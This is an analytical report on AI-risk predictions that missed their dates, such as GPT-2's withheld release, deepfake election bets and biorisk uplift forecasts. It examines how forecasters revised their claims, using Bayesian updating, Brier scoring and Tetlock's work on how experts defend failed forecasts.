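# Predictions of AI danger that did not come true on time, and how those who made them revised their claims

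## What was predicted, by whom, and what counts as a failed prediction

Since 2018, AI companies, safety researchers, scholars of disinformation and government officials have warned that artificial intelligence would soon make serious harms easier to commit, including machine-written propaganda, faked videos of politicians, biological weapons and automated hacking. Many gave a date, or at least a span of months or years. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Nine months later it published the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

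OpenAI did not say when misuse would come or how likely it was, and it added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". People still often describe the episode as a failed prediction. Judging this case and the many like it requires some defined terms and close attention to what each speaker claimed.

### Terms

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can then write, translate or summarise. What it learns is stored in numbers called parameters, or weights, and the full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, which lets anyone run or alter the model. Staged release means publishing a model in steps, from weaker to stronger versions or from few users to many, while watching for misuse. OpenAI began using that phrase for GPT-2 only in May 2019, which MIT Technology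 Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. A deepfake is a synthetic image, audio clip or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not.

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would enable serious harm if people misused it or lost control of it, whether or not any harm has occurred. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial, such as one in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to rebuild a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of the internet-only group finished the three core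 tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with language models. Chance could explain this gap, so the trial detected no uplift from the models of mid-2025.

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a policy requires extra safeguards. A compute threshold is a set number of training calculations, used only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish both from a risk threshold, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. No AI company appeared to have a clear risk threshold when they wrote. A company that announces it has crossed a capability threshold is therefore reporting what a model can do, and may have no estimate of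 how likely harm is.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will occur.

### Four kinds of statement

Predictions with a deadline are the easiest to check. In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world by the end of the year. According to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018), which quotes Wired, the video had to pass 2 million views before anyone debunked it, and the prize was a Manhattan cocktail. The prediction would fail if no such video appeared by 31 December 2018. A year after the bet, Valley News carried a report that AI-generated videos had "yet to drive their own political scandal in the U.S.", which is consistent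 with her losing, though the bet covered every country.

The same report mentions a distorted video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, which slurred her speech and drew more than 3 million views. It came too late for the bet and would not have won anyway, because somebody made it with simple edits to real footage. Arguably, the people worried about faked video were roughly right about the deception and wrong about the tool, but Crootof bet a cocktail on a different claim. Her opponents were vaguer still. ISPR's *Presence and deepfake video* (2018), a digest of press coverage, reports that even those betting against a scandal in the 2018 American midterms thought it a matter of "when", a belief that can never be proved wrong because it has no date attached.

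A probability is much harder to refute with a single outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. A 2028 without such an epidemic would refute neither estimate, since even the higher one gives that outcome a 98.5% chance. Testing whether forecasters are calibrated requires scoring many such forecasts together. One forecast in the survey could be tested sooner. Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

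OpenAI's 2019 announcement was a different kind of claim, a precautionary warning, which calls for action against a harm that the speaker need not think likely. The company listed things malicious people could do with GPT-2, such as writing misleading news or automating spam, but did not say how likely any of them were. Nine months without apparent misuse do not refute a list of possibilities. Showing that the model could not do those things would refute the warning, as would showing that the delay did more harm than good. OpenAI conceded from the start that some outside researchers could reproduce the model. Speakers who warn in this way are responding to what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early can entrench useless measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. The dilemma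 is real, but it also gives people an excuse to repeat a warning indefinitely without saying how likely the harm is.

Compute thresholds in laws and policy proposals also imply danger at some level without asserting it. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, and a former US executive order set reporting duties above 10^26. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments might pause AI development, cites 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling but concedes that compute is an indirect proxy for risk. A harmless model above the threshold does not prove the rule wrong if, as Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the threshold is an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Such a filter fails if it misses dangerous models,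 or if it flags so many harmless ones that the scrutiny is wasted. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that a threshold below the level of the most advanced models is the most cautious choice and may create unnecessary burdens. Supporters of a low threshold have therefore accepted some false alarms in advance. But if one of them claims that any model above the threshold will cause a catastrophe, that is a prediction, and every harmless model above the threshold is evidence against it.

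Real statements mix these kinds. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in making biological weapons required knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) saw a "substantial risk" that AI systems would supply all the missing steps in two to three years, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". This prediction has a date, a likelihood without a number and a condition, and it came with a request for mandatory testing. At the same hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal told the witnesses that "a number of you have put the timeline at two years" before some of the most severe biological dangers appeared (The Washington Times, 2023). He was addressing several people, but as a version of Amodei's claim, his sentence omits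 the condition, the hedge and the later end of the range. Someone scoring it would look for biological dangers by July 2025, whereas Amodei's claim ran to July 2026 and concerned what AI systems without guardrails would be able to do.

### Capability, use and harm

A predicted danger may fail to appear because the capability doesn't arrive, bad actors don't use it, or their use doesn't cause large-scale harm. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a capability arrives by some date, a 20% chance that someone then makes a serious attempt to misuse it, and a 10% chance that such an attempt causes large-scale harm. The chance of disaster is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.8%. This forecaster could sound alarmed in public and be right about the capability, yet still think disaster very unlikely.

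Koessler and colleagues point out that whether a capability leads to harm depends partly on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. They also observe that AI companies setting capability thresholds in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and seldom how likely that was. Much of what companies said in those years therefore concerns only capabilities, and the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against it.

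Hacking shows that AI capability, use and harm can arrive separately. When Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026) reports that no model could complete these tasks before April 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite company analyses that found criminals and state-associated groups already using AI tools to help with their operations. The resulting damage is harder to establish because systematic data on the prevalence and severity of harm remain limited for most AI risks.

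That gap in the data affects what anyone can conclude when a predicted harm has not been seen by the expected date. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is hard to miss, so a lack of reports is strong evidence that it didn't happen. A lack of reports is rather weak evidence against a propaganda campaign that uses a language model to write its posts, because such a campaign may leave nothing to find. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that it could not be aware of all threats.

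### Who made the claims

Company policy teams write the release announcements, safety policies and testimony. They see new models before outsiders do, and their companies have a commercial interest in those models. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". But a company that withholds a product loses sales, so the incentives are mixed.

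The effective altruist and rationalist safety community is a looser group. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and rationalists gathered online to study probability and sound reasoning. Members of both worry chiefly about AI systems escaping human control and, at worst, causing human extinction. Critics have accused them of repeatedly raising false alarms. Disinformation researchers include lawyers such as Crootof and specialists in digital forensics such as Hany Farid of Berkeley, who said in 2019 that people working on video synthesis outnumbered those working on detection by 100 to 1. The biosecurity specialists come from laboratories and research institutes. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's survey of 46 of these specialists, 59% of whom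 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Governments have mostly used other people's forecasts in speeches and rules.

Sceptics also made predictions, which should be judged by the same standard. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) describes a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, who said that GPT-2 was "nothing special" and that OpenAI wanted media attention. They seem to have been right to doubt that GPT-2 was dangerous, but the suggestion that the press had nothing to cover looks wrong, given that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

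The groups overlap. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement four years before his testimony, and OpenAI thanked Crootof for comments on a draft. But one group's failed prediction counts against another group's claim only to the extent that the two share a premise. Whether a deepfake upset an election in 2018 has no bearing on whether a language model can troubleshoot a virus culture. An example of a shared premise is that cheaper fakes lead to more deception, which OpenAI applied to text by analogy with deepfakes.

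Pooling "the experts" also hides differences within a single field. Before the Active Site results came out, the median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with a proven forecasting record, expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%, so both forecasts were too high, the virologists' by far more. Parry and colleagues had only 17 virologists in their sample, however, and caution against firm conclusions.

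### The selection problem

The forecasts that people remember are a poor sample of the forecasts that people made. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, journalists brought up GPT-2, from seven years earlier. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) quoted OpenAI as declaring GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". That phrase does not occur in the February 2019 announcement, which called the decision an experiment. The retelling turned a hedged precaution into a flat assertion, which is much easier to count as a failed prediction.

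Predictions that come true get less attention. In 2025 Anthropic wrote of "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, its stricter tier of protection, and it later activated them for a new release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) mentions both steps only in passing, in its introduction. The prediction was a modest success, since Anthropic wrote the standard and decided when to apply it, and needing a safeguard is not the same as suffering an attack. But a tally of company warnings that includes GPT-2 should include this one.

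Other forecasts leave no record, whether someone privately expected the 2018 elections to pass without a deepfake scandal or expected chaos. The total number of forecasts is therefore unknown, so nobody can work out a success rate from the famous cases. Among recorded forecasts, the precise ones are easier to fault. Crootof named a year and a number of views, so anyone can check the bet, while those who answered that a scandal was only a matter of time have never had to concede anything.

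## What the absence of a predicted harm should do to a belief

A year without the predicted harm is evidence against a high estimate of the risk. Critics tend to conclude that the forecaster was wrong, and forecasters that the danger is merely late, but both usually go too far. A short calculation shows how strong this evidence is.

### Bayes' rule for a quiet year

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Take someone who cannot decide between two views of some harm, say a cyberattack of a stated size. On the high-risk view (H), the harm has a 40% chance of happening in any one year. On the low-risk view (L), it has a 4% chance. After a year without the harm, the probability that the high-risk view is right becomes

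P(H | quiet) = P(H) × P(quiet | H) / [P(H) × P(quiet | H) + P(L) × P(quiet | L)]

The upright bar means "given", so P(quiet | H) is the chance of a quiet year if the high-risk view is right, which is 60%. On the low-risk view a quiet year has a 96% chance. Someone who began at even odds therefore gets

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.96) = 0.30 / 0.78 ≈ 38%

A second year without the harm lowers the probability of the high-risk view to 28%, and a fifth lowers it to 9%. Each such year multiplies the odds on that view by 0.6/0.96, or 0.625. So a person who still gives it 38% after one year is responding reasonably to the evidence, while a person who still gives it 50% after five years has ignored most of the evidence.

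If the two views instead put the yearly chance of harm at 2% and 0.2%, the first estimate is still ten times the second, but a quiet year is very likely under both. One quiet year lowers confidence in the high-risk view only from 50% to 49.5%, and it would take 52 to lower it as far as two did in the first example. A single occurrence of the harm would raise it to 91% in either example. Quiet years therefore do little to refute a warning about a rare catastrophe, but they are no reason to believe it either.

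The evidence has to come from something other than the absence of harm, usually from the steps that lead up to the harm. The forecaster in the earlier example was 90% sure that a capability would arrive but put the chance of disaster at only 1.8%. After a year with no disaster, this forecaster's confidence that the capability arrived should fall only to 89.8%. Anyone who argues that AI models can't help attackers because no attack has caused a disaster is relying on that drop of a fifth of a percentage point, when testing the models would be far more informative.

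These calculations also assume that the yearly chance of harm stays the same, which is doubtful for AI. If someone thinks that the models of 2019 carried a 2% risk and those of 2026 carry a 40% risk, the absence of harm in 2019 is barely evidence against their view. But forecasters who expect the risk to rise should say when, because otherwise they can keep moving the predicted harm to the following year.

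### Harms nobody notices and harms somebody prevents

So far "quiet" has meant that the harm did not happen, but people usually know only that nobody reported it. If observers would notice only half of such harms, the chance of a year without reports rises to 80% on the high-risk view (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) and to 98% on the low-risk view. After one such year, the probability of the high-risk view is about 45%, compared with 38% if observers would notice every harm. If they would notice only a tenth, the probability is 49%, so a year without reports is almost no evidence against the high-risk view.

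The absence of observed harm can reasonably count for less when the predicted harm is hard to detect, as with covert propaganda, but not when it would be obvious, as with an epidemic. Someone who says the harm is hidden should expect better detection to find it. If investigators improve their methods and still find nothing, the absence should again count fully against the prediction.

The warning may also have changed the outcome. Suppose the 40% and 4% estimates assumed that people would ignore the warning, but people instead built defences that stop three-quarters of such harms. The yearly chance of harm drops to 10% on the high-risk view and 1% on the low-risk view. After a year without harm, the probability that the high-risk view is right is then about 48%. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which better preparation for a danger makes the danger look more exaggerated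 afterwards.

The usual example is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, and many people feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read the year as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Only scattered, mostly minor faults occurred that day. Many people decided that the fears had been unfounded, while programmers who had done the repairs thought the lack of serious faults showed that their work had succeeded.

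The lack of serious failures cannot settle that argument on its own, because both sides would have expected it. A comparison with places that prepared less is more useful. Italy, South Korea and some other countries had a reputation for doing little or starting late, and they too had few serious failures. That suggests some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. But programmers had found and fixed real date faults, and latecomers could install software that suppliers had already corrected for other customers, so the comparison doesn't show that the repairs were pointless.

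A forecaster who claims that a warning prevented the predicted harm needs some evidence besides the harm's absence. For instance, an AI company that credits its safeguards could publish the misuse attempts it blocked, or compare its model with a similar one that had no safeguards. Without such evidence, the forecaster could claim to have been right whether or not the harm occurred.

### Scoring forecasters, and why rare events resist it

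A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a forecaster has good judgment. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes a general who expects to win a battle and loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a longer record of forecasts can help to tell which.

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

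Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. (Some scorers add the error for "no" to the error for "yes", which doubles every score.) Suppose a forecaster gives four events chances of 90%, 70%, 20% and 10%, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and their average is 0.1375. Nearly all of it comes from the 70% forecast, because squaring gives extra weight to confident mistakes.

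Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Someone who answered 25% every time would score 0.1875 and be perfectly calibrated, since one event in four happened, but their forecasts wouldn't help identify which one. Forecasters call the ability to tell which events will happen discrimination. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner’s Superforecasting* lists discrimination and calibration as separate parts of being good at forecasting.

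This method works poorly for rare harms. If a catastrophe has a true chance of 2% a year, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 0.2%, the one who understated the danger tenfold gets the better score in 98 years out of 100, and has an 82% chance of staying ahead for ten years running. The gap between their scores in a quiet year is only about 0.0004, so errors on any other questions they answered would hide it. The accurate forecaster pulls ahead only after the catastrophe happens, and if it is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

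Pooling many rare events helps if they are alike, as house fires are for insurers. Warnings about AI mostly concern unprecedented events, made possible by models that are replaced within a year or so, and it isn't clear which of these events can be pooled. The practical substitute is to score the people who make the warnings on questions that are resolved sooner and more often, such as when a model will pass a given test. Skill at those questions is some reason to trust a forecaster about rare harms, though it may not carry over.

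### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on world politics for about two decades, and went back to those whose forecasts had failed. *Everybody's an Expert* (2005), the New Yorker's review of his book *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that they rarely admitted error. They said that they had been wrong only about the timing, that an improbable event had blindsided them, that they had been almost right, or that they had been wrong for the right reasons.

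Tetlock wanted to know how common such defences were and whether they were reasonable. Before the outcome was known, he asked experts how likely an event was if their own understanding of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if a rival's was. Bayes' rule needs these two conditional probabilities, so he could calculate how far each expert should revise their beliefs. CXO Advisory's summary of the book describes Bayesian updating as the benchmark.

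Most experts changed their beliefs too little. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. According to the review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, when an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their estimates by about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by about 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs revised theirs in the wrong direction. In the 40% and 4% example, the estimate should fall to 38% after one quiet year, but a typical fox would stop at 43% and a typical hedgehog at 48%.

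Tetlock's earlier research, summarised in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), also found that experts with a strong preference for simple explanations and firm conclusions were the most prone to overconfidence and to keeping beliefs that events had undermined. Mistaken experts who relied heavily on the defences barely lowered their confidence, while those who did not use them became less confident. Tetlock did not dismiss the defences, because any of them may be correct in a particular case.

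"I was only wrong about the timing" is a fair defense if the things that were supposed to lead to the harm are visibly under way, and if the forecaster then moves the date and lowers the probability for the near future. It becomes less convincing each time the forecaster uses it. Suppose someone gives a harm a 60% chance of happening within three years and repeats the forecast every January. At a constant rate, that is about 26% a year, so the chance of five years passing without the harm was only 22%. That could happen by luck, but the forecaster should no longer be saying 60%. Forecasters can also be wrong about timing in the other direction, as were the biosecurity experts who did not expect AI to match top virologists until after 2030 and saw it happen sooner.

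The claim that a predicted harm nearly happened needs a near miss that others can see. In 1988, some experts predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. They later defended this prediction by pointing to the hardliners' failed coup of August 1991. The coup attempt gives their defence some support, though how close it came to succeeding is a matter of judgment. But people use this argument selectively. If the coup nearly succeeded, experts who had predicted reform were nearly wrong and should give up some credit, but experts seldom volunteer to do so.

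An outside shock excuses a failed forecast if the forecaster said beforehand that roughly that kind of shock could upset it. Some observers of South Africa who had expected white minority rule to last later said that only the presence of two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, had kept it from lasting. They may be right, but a stated probability should already allow for surprises. Someone who says 90% has left 10% for everything that might upset the forecast, and can't use a surprise as an excuse afterwards.

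A related defence is that a forecaster said a harm would follow unless governments acted, and governments acted, so the prediction was never tested. This defence is legitimate if the original forecast stated the condition specifically enough for others to check whether it held. "Without adequate safeguards" is a weak condition, because the forecaster can decide afterwards what was adequate.

The last defence is that the forecast was wrong but was the right mistake to make. American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In a passage from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* that Econlib reproduces, the political scientist Robert Jervis judges that conclusion both reasonable and wrong. He still faulted the agencies: "There were not only errors but correctable ones." Correcting them would have made the assessments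 less certain without reversing them. The defence can therefore justify a decision taken under uncertainty, but not overconfidence. A company that delays a model because a small chance of disaster outweighs the harm of waiting may have made the right mistake. If it also said that disaster was likely, the fact that the delay did little harm does not justify that claim.

### How many false alarms a danger is worth

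Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, uses the fable of the boy who cried wolf to argue for accepting mistakes made out of caution. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, an alarm is worth raising whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, even if that means up to 99 false alarms for each real attack. People who warn at the right moments will then usually see nothing happen, and others will accuse them of crying wolf even though, unlike the boy in the fable, they are not lying.

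Grace admits that if low odds excuse every false alarm, an alarmist can never be held accountable. She proposes collecting and scoring the forecasts of people and movements over time, which is sensible, though scoring will still miss the rarest harms. The arithmetic also assumes that an alarm always saves the flock. If the villagers drive off the wolf only half the time, an alarm is worthwhile only when the chance of a wolf is at least 2%, and the number of acceptable false alarms falls to 49.

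A more serious objection is that the people who respond to a warning may have different stakes from the person who gives it. An unanswered wolf attack would harm the shepherd a hundred times as much as a false alarm. For the neighbours, who own few sheep and have their own work to do, the ratio may be only ten to one, so they should come running only if the chance of a wolf is above 10%. The shepherd's twentieth false alarm may be worthwhile for the shepherd but waste the neighbours' time. If they stop coming, nobody will answer the next alarm, even if there is a wolf.

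Bayes' rule shows how quickly that can happen. Suppose the neighbours think it equally likely that the shepherd's alarms are right 30% of the time or 1% of the time. At the first alarm, they put the chance of a wolf at 15.5% and come. After two false alarms, they put the chance at the next one at 10.7% and still come. After three, they put it at 8.6% and stay at home, which is neither foolish nor vindictive. The shepherd is also right to go on calling, because a 1% chance of a wolf is enough to justify an alarm.

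The shepherd can partly solve this problem by shouting a probability, though some neighbours will still stay at home. Those who hear "about 5%" can weigh it against what they would lose by coming, and a run of false alarms at 5% damages the shepherd's credibility far less than the same run of unqualified cries of "wolf". Those who warn about AI face a similar problem when they ask companies to delay products or governments to pass laws, since much of the burden falls on people who may rate the danger, or their own share of it, much lower. If a warning gives no probability, these people have to guess whether the speaker means 1% or 50%, and they feel misled when they guess too high.

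### Revising a theory and rescuing it

Forecasts usually rest on a wider theory, and one failure rarely shows which part of the theory is at fault. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, argued that scientists reasonably protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it. He called a research programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be correct, and degenerating if its revisions only explain away failures after the event.

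Two episodes in astronomy show why a revision made to save a theory can't be judged right away. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet should be, and astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. He later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet close to the Sun, but nobody ever found it, and physicists eventually had to replace Newton's theory to account for Mercury. The two explanations looked equally reasonable when Le Verrier proposed them, and astronomers could test both by looking for the planet. A forecaster who says that propagandists haven't needed language models because human writers are cheap has made the same kind of revision, provided that it leads to a prediction about what will happen when models become much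 cheaper than writers.

The best-known study of believers after a failed prediction is far less reliable than its fame suggests. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, psychologists who had infiltrated the group, reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that the committed believers kept their faith after the failure and began seeking converts with new energy. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs and how people relieve it. Critics have since applied the story to many kinds of failed forecasters.

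*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, which had recently become available to historians. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's chief followers, had sent out announcements, a magazine had printed them, and a book was planned. The researchers also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and on the night the prediction failed he dismissed Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out, came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message that the group's goodness had averted the flood only after that. The group soon dissolved, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a physical rescue.

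Part of Kelly's case is an argument from absence. Martin went on teaching for decades under another name, and the 24 volumes of her teachings that her followers compiled neither defend the prophecy nor repeat the message. This is strong evidence that she no longer cared about the prophecy, because otherwise it would very probably have appeared somewhere in them. Kelly found no formal recantation by Laughead or his wife. All three gave up the prediction but kept the theory behind it, and continued to believe in messages from space. Laughead also reinterpreted the prediction after it failed, suggesting that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted".

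The later research that Kelly reviews mostly fails to find the surge in recruiting. Failed predictions led Jehovah's Witnesses to preach less and left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic. Scholars of religion have nonetheless held that such groups usually survive. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than defunct ones, and that two of the five cases in one influential review had broken up immediately. AI forecasts have the same problem, because people who quietly stop believing in a danger also stop writing about it. The forecasters who remain visible after a failure will therefore tend to be the ones who explained it away.

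A commenter in the online discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that, if Kelly is right, the psychologists are a much better example than Martin's followers of people who respond to a failed prediction by spreading their theory more energetically.

### Five tests of a genuine revision

None of these writers offers a checklist, but their work suggests five tests for telling genuine updating from post hoc reinterpretation.

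1. The forecaster names the premise that failed. "We were too pessimistic" identifies nothing. "We assumed that propagandists were short of text, when what they lacked was an audience" identifies a belief that the forecaster can now drop wherever else it was in use.
2. A probability or a policy changes, by roughly as much as the evidence warrants. For a harm put at 40% a year, that is a visible drop within a year or two. For one put at 2%, it may be too small to notice, and a forecaster who changes nothing after one quiet year has done nothing wrong.
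3. The revised view leads to a new prediction that others can check, preferably one that would surprise people who hold a different view. This is Lakatos's requirement, and an explanation that only covers the past does not meet it.
4. The forecaster treats hits and misses alike. Someone who discounts a failed forecast because it nearly came true should also discount a successful one that nearly failed. A sceptic who counts every quiet year as a victory has to count an early arrival as a defeat.
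5. The excuse was available before the outcome. A condition, a range of dates or a reason to expect hidden harm counts for much more if the forecaster stated it at the time.

A forecaster may discover the correct explanation for a failed prediction only after the failure. Le Verrier proposed an extra planet only after Uranus was already off course. A late explanation can still be credible if it leads to a new prediction that succeeds. An explanation given in advance also needs evidence. If the harm does not appear, Dario Amodei may fairly cite the condition about guardrails in his 2023 Senate testimony, but somebody would still have to show that guardrails prevented the harm, rather than a shortage of capable or willing attackers.

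## Case records of models withheld or staged, from GPT-2 onwards

GPT-2 is a good case for these tests because OpenAI explained its decision in February 2019, reported on it three more times that year, and returned to the subject in 2022 and 2025. Readers can compare what the company wrote before the outcome with what it later said it had been thinking.

### The reasons OpenAI gave in February 2019

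After listing benefits such as writing assistants and better translation, OpenAI wrote that "we can also imagine" four malicious uses: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). Its closest statement to a forecast was that text generators, along with synthetic images, audio and video, were making disinformation campaigns cheaper.

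OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 produced reasonable text only about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Anyone using it for propaganda would have had to discard much of its output.

OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million), and withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset. It expected the delay to limit how many organisations could reproduce the full model at first, and to give researchers time to discuss what such systems might do. It also hoped that the experiment would "serve as a case study" for later decisions about publishing AI research. OpenAI had therefore stated this purpose from the start, before it described the exercise in November as a test case for future models, by which time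 the feared misuse had not appeared.

### How "too dangerous to release" became the summary

The press heard about GPT-2 before most researchers did. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI emailed selected journalists who had agreed not to publish before a set time, so several alarming articles appeared together on 14 February. About half of the email concerned GPT-2 and half the ethics of releasing such models in general, which made it easy to apply the general worry to GPT-2. Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". According to a critical post carried by Zeus News, nearly every other news site paraphrased the first few stories within days.

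OpenAI then said that it had not meant journalists to think GPT-2 was known to be dangerous. It said it wasn't sure that GPT-2 was safe, and that it was more concerned about text generators as a class. The February post supports this, since it justified the decision by "concerns about large language models" in general. But OpenAI had briefed reporters under embargo on a model it was withholding, so it should have expected the headlines.

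Specialists soon repeated the headline version. Rowan Zellers, a University of Washington doctoral student who worked on a similar model, wrote in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019) that OpenAI's model had been "deemed 'too dangerous to release'".

### The four releases and the evidence behind them

In May 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. OpenAI judged this version's potential for misuse to be higher than the smallest version's but substantially lower than the full model's, and believed that many other groups could already build something similar. It also published a large set of sample outputs from all four versions, so that others could train detectors of generated text, and shared the two largest versions with selected partners.

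The third version, with 774 million parameters, followed in August. By then OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had released a full-sized copy. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, had shown people news stories that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the post announcing the August release, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

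Later that month two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, published the weights of a full-sized replica. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reports results similar to GPT-2's on most of their tests. Replication was not trivial, though. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model of the same size in June with at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and it was far weaker. On one standard test of text prediction, where lower scores are better, Leahy's *Addendum* gives 43.8 for the copy and 18.7 for GPT-2. Leahy had intended to publish the weights but decided against it after talking with other researchers.

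OpenAI released the full model in November and published its fullest account of the evidence. By then Kreps and McCain had repeated their work, using a script to screen out obvious faults instead of having a person choose the best samples. Readers scored the text for clarity, accuracy and believability, which the researchers combined into a credibility score out of ten. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. The company took the small final gain as a reason to release the full model.

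That is a fair argument about the last step, and it also implies that most of the added persuasiveness had reached the public in August, when OpenAI was calling the Cornell results a reason for caution. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the staged release, says that many readers in the later study noticed errors in the text but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

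A second group of partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, tested whether extremists could adapt the model. The researchers fine-tuned four versions of GPT-2, continuing its training on writing by white supremacists, Marxists, jihadist Islamists or anarchists. They then compared the most distinctive words in each version's output and checked whether the outputs separated cleanly by ideology. Each version picked up its ideology fairly quickly and wrote consistent propaganda for it. The tests established a modest dangerous capability, but they did not show that any extremist group wanted the tool or that its members couldn't already write enough themselves.

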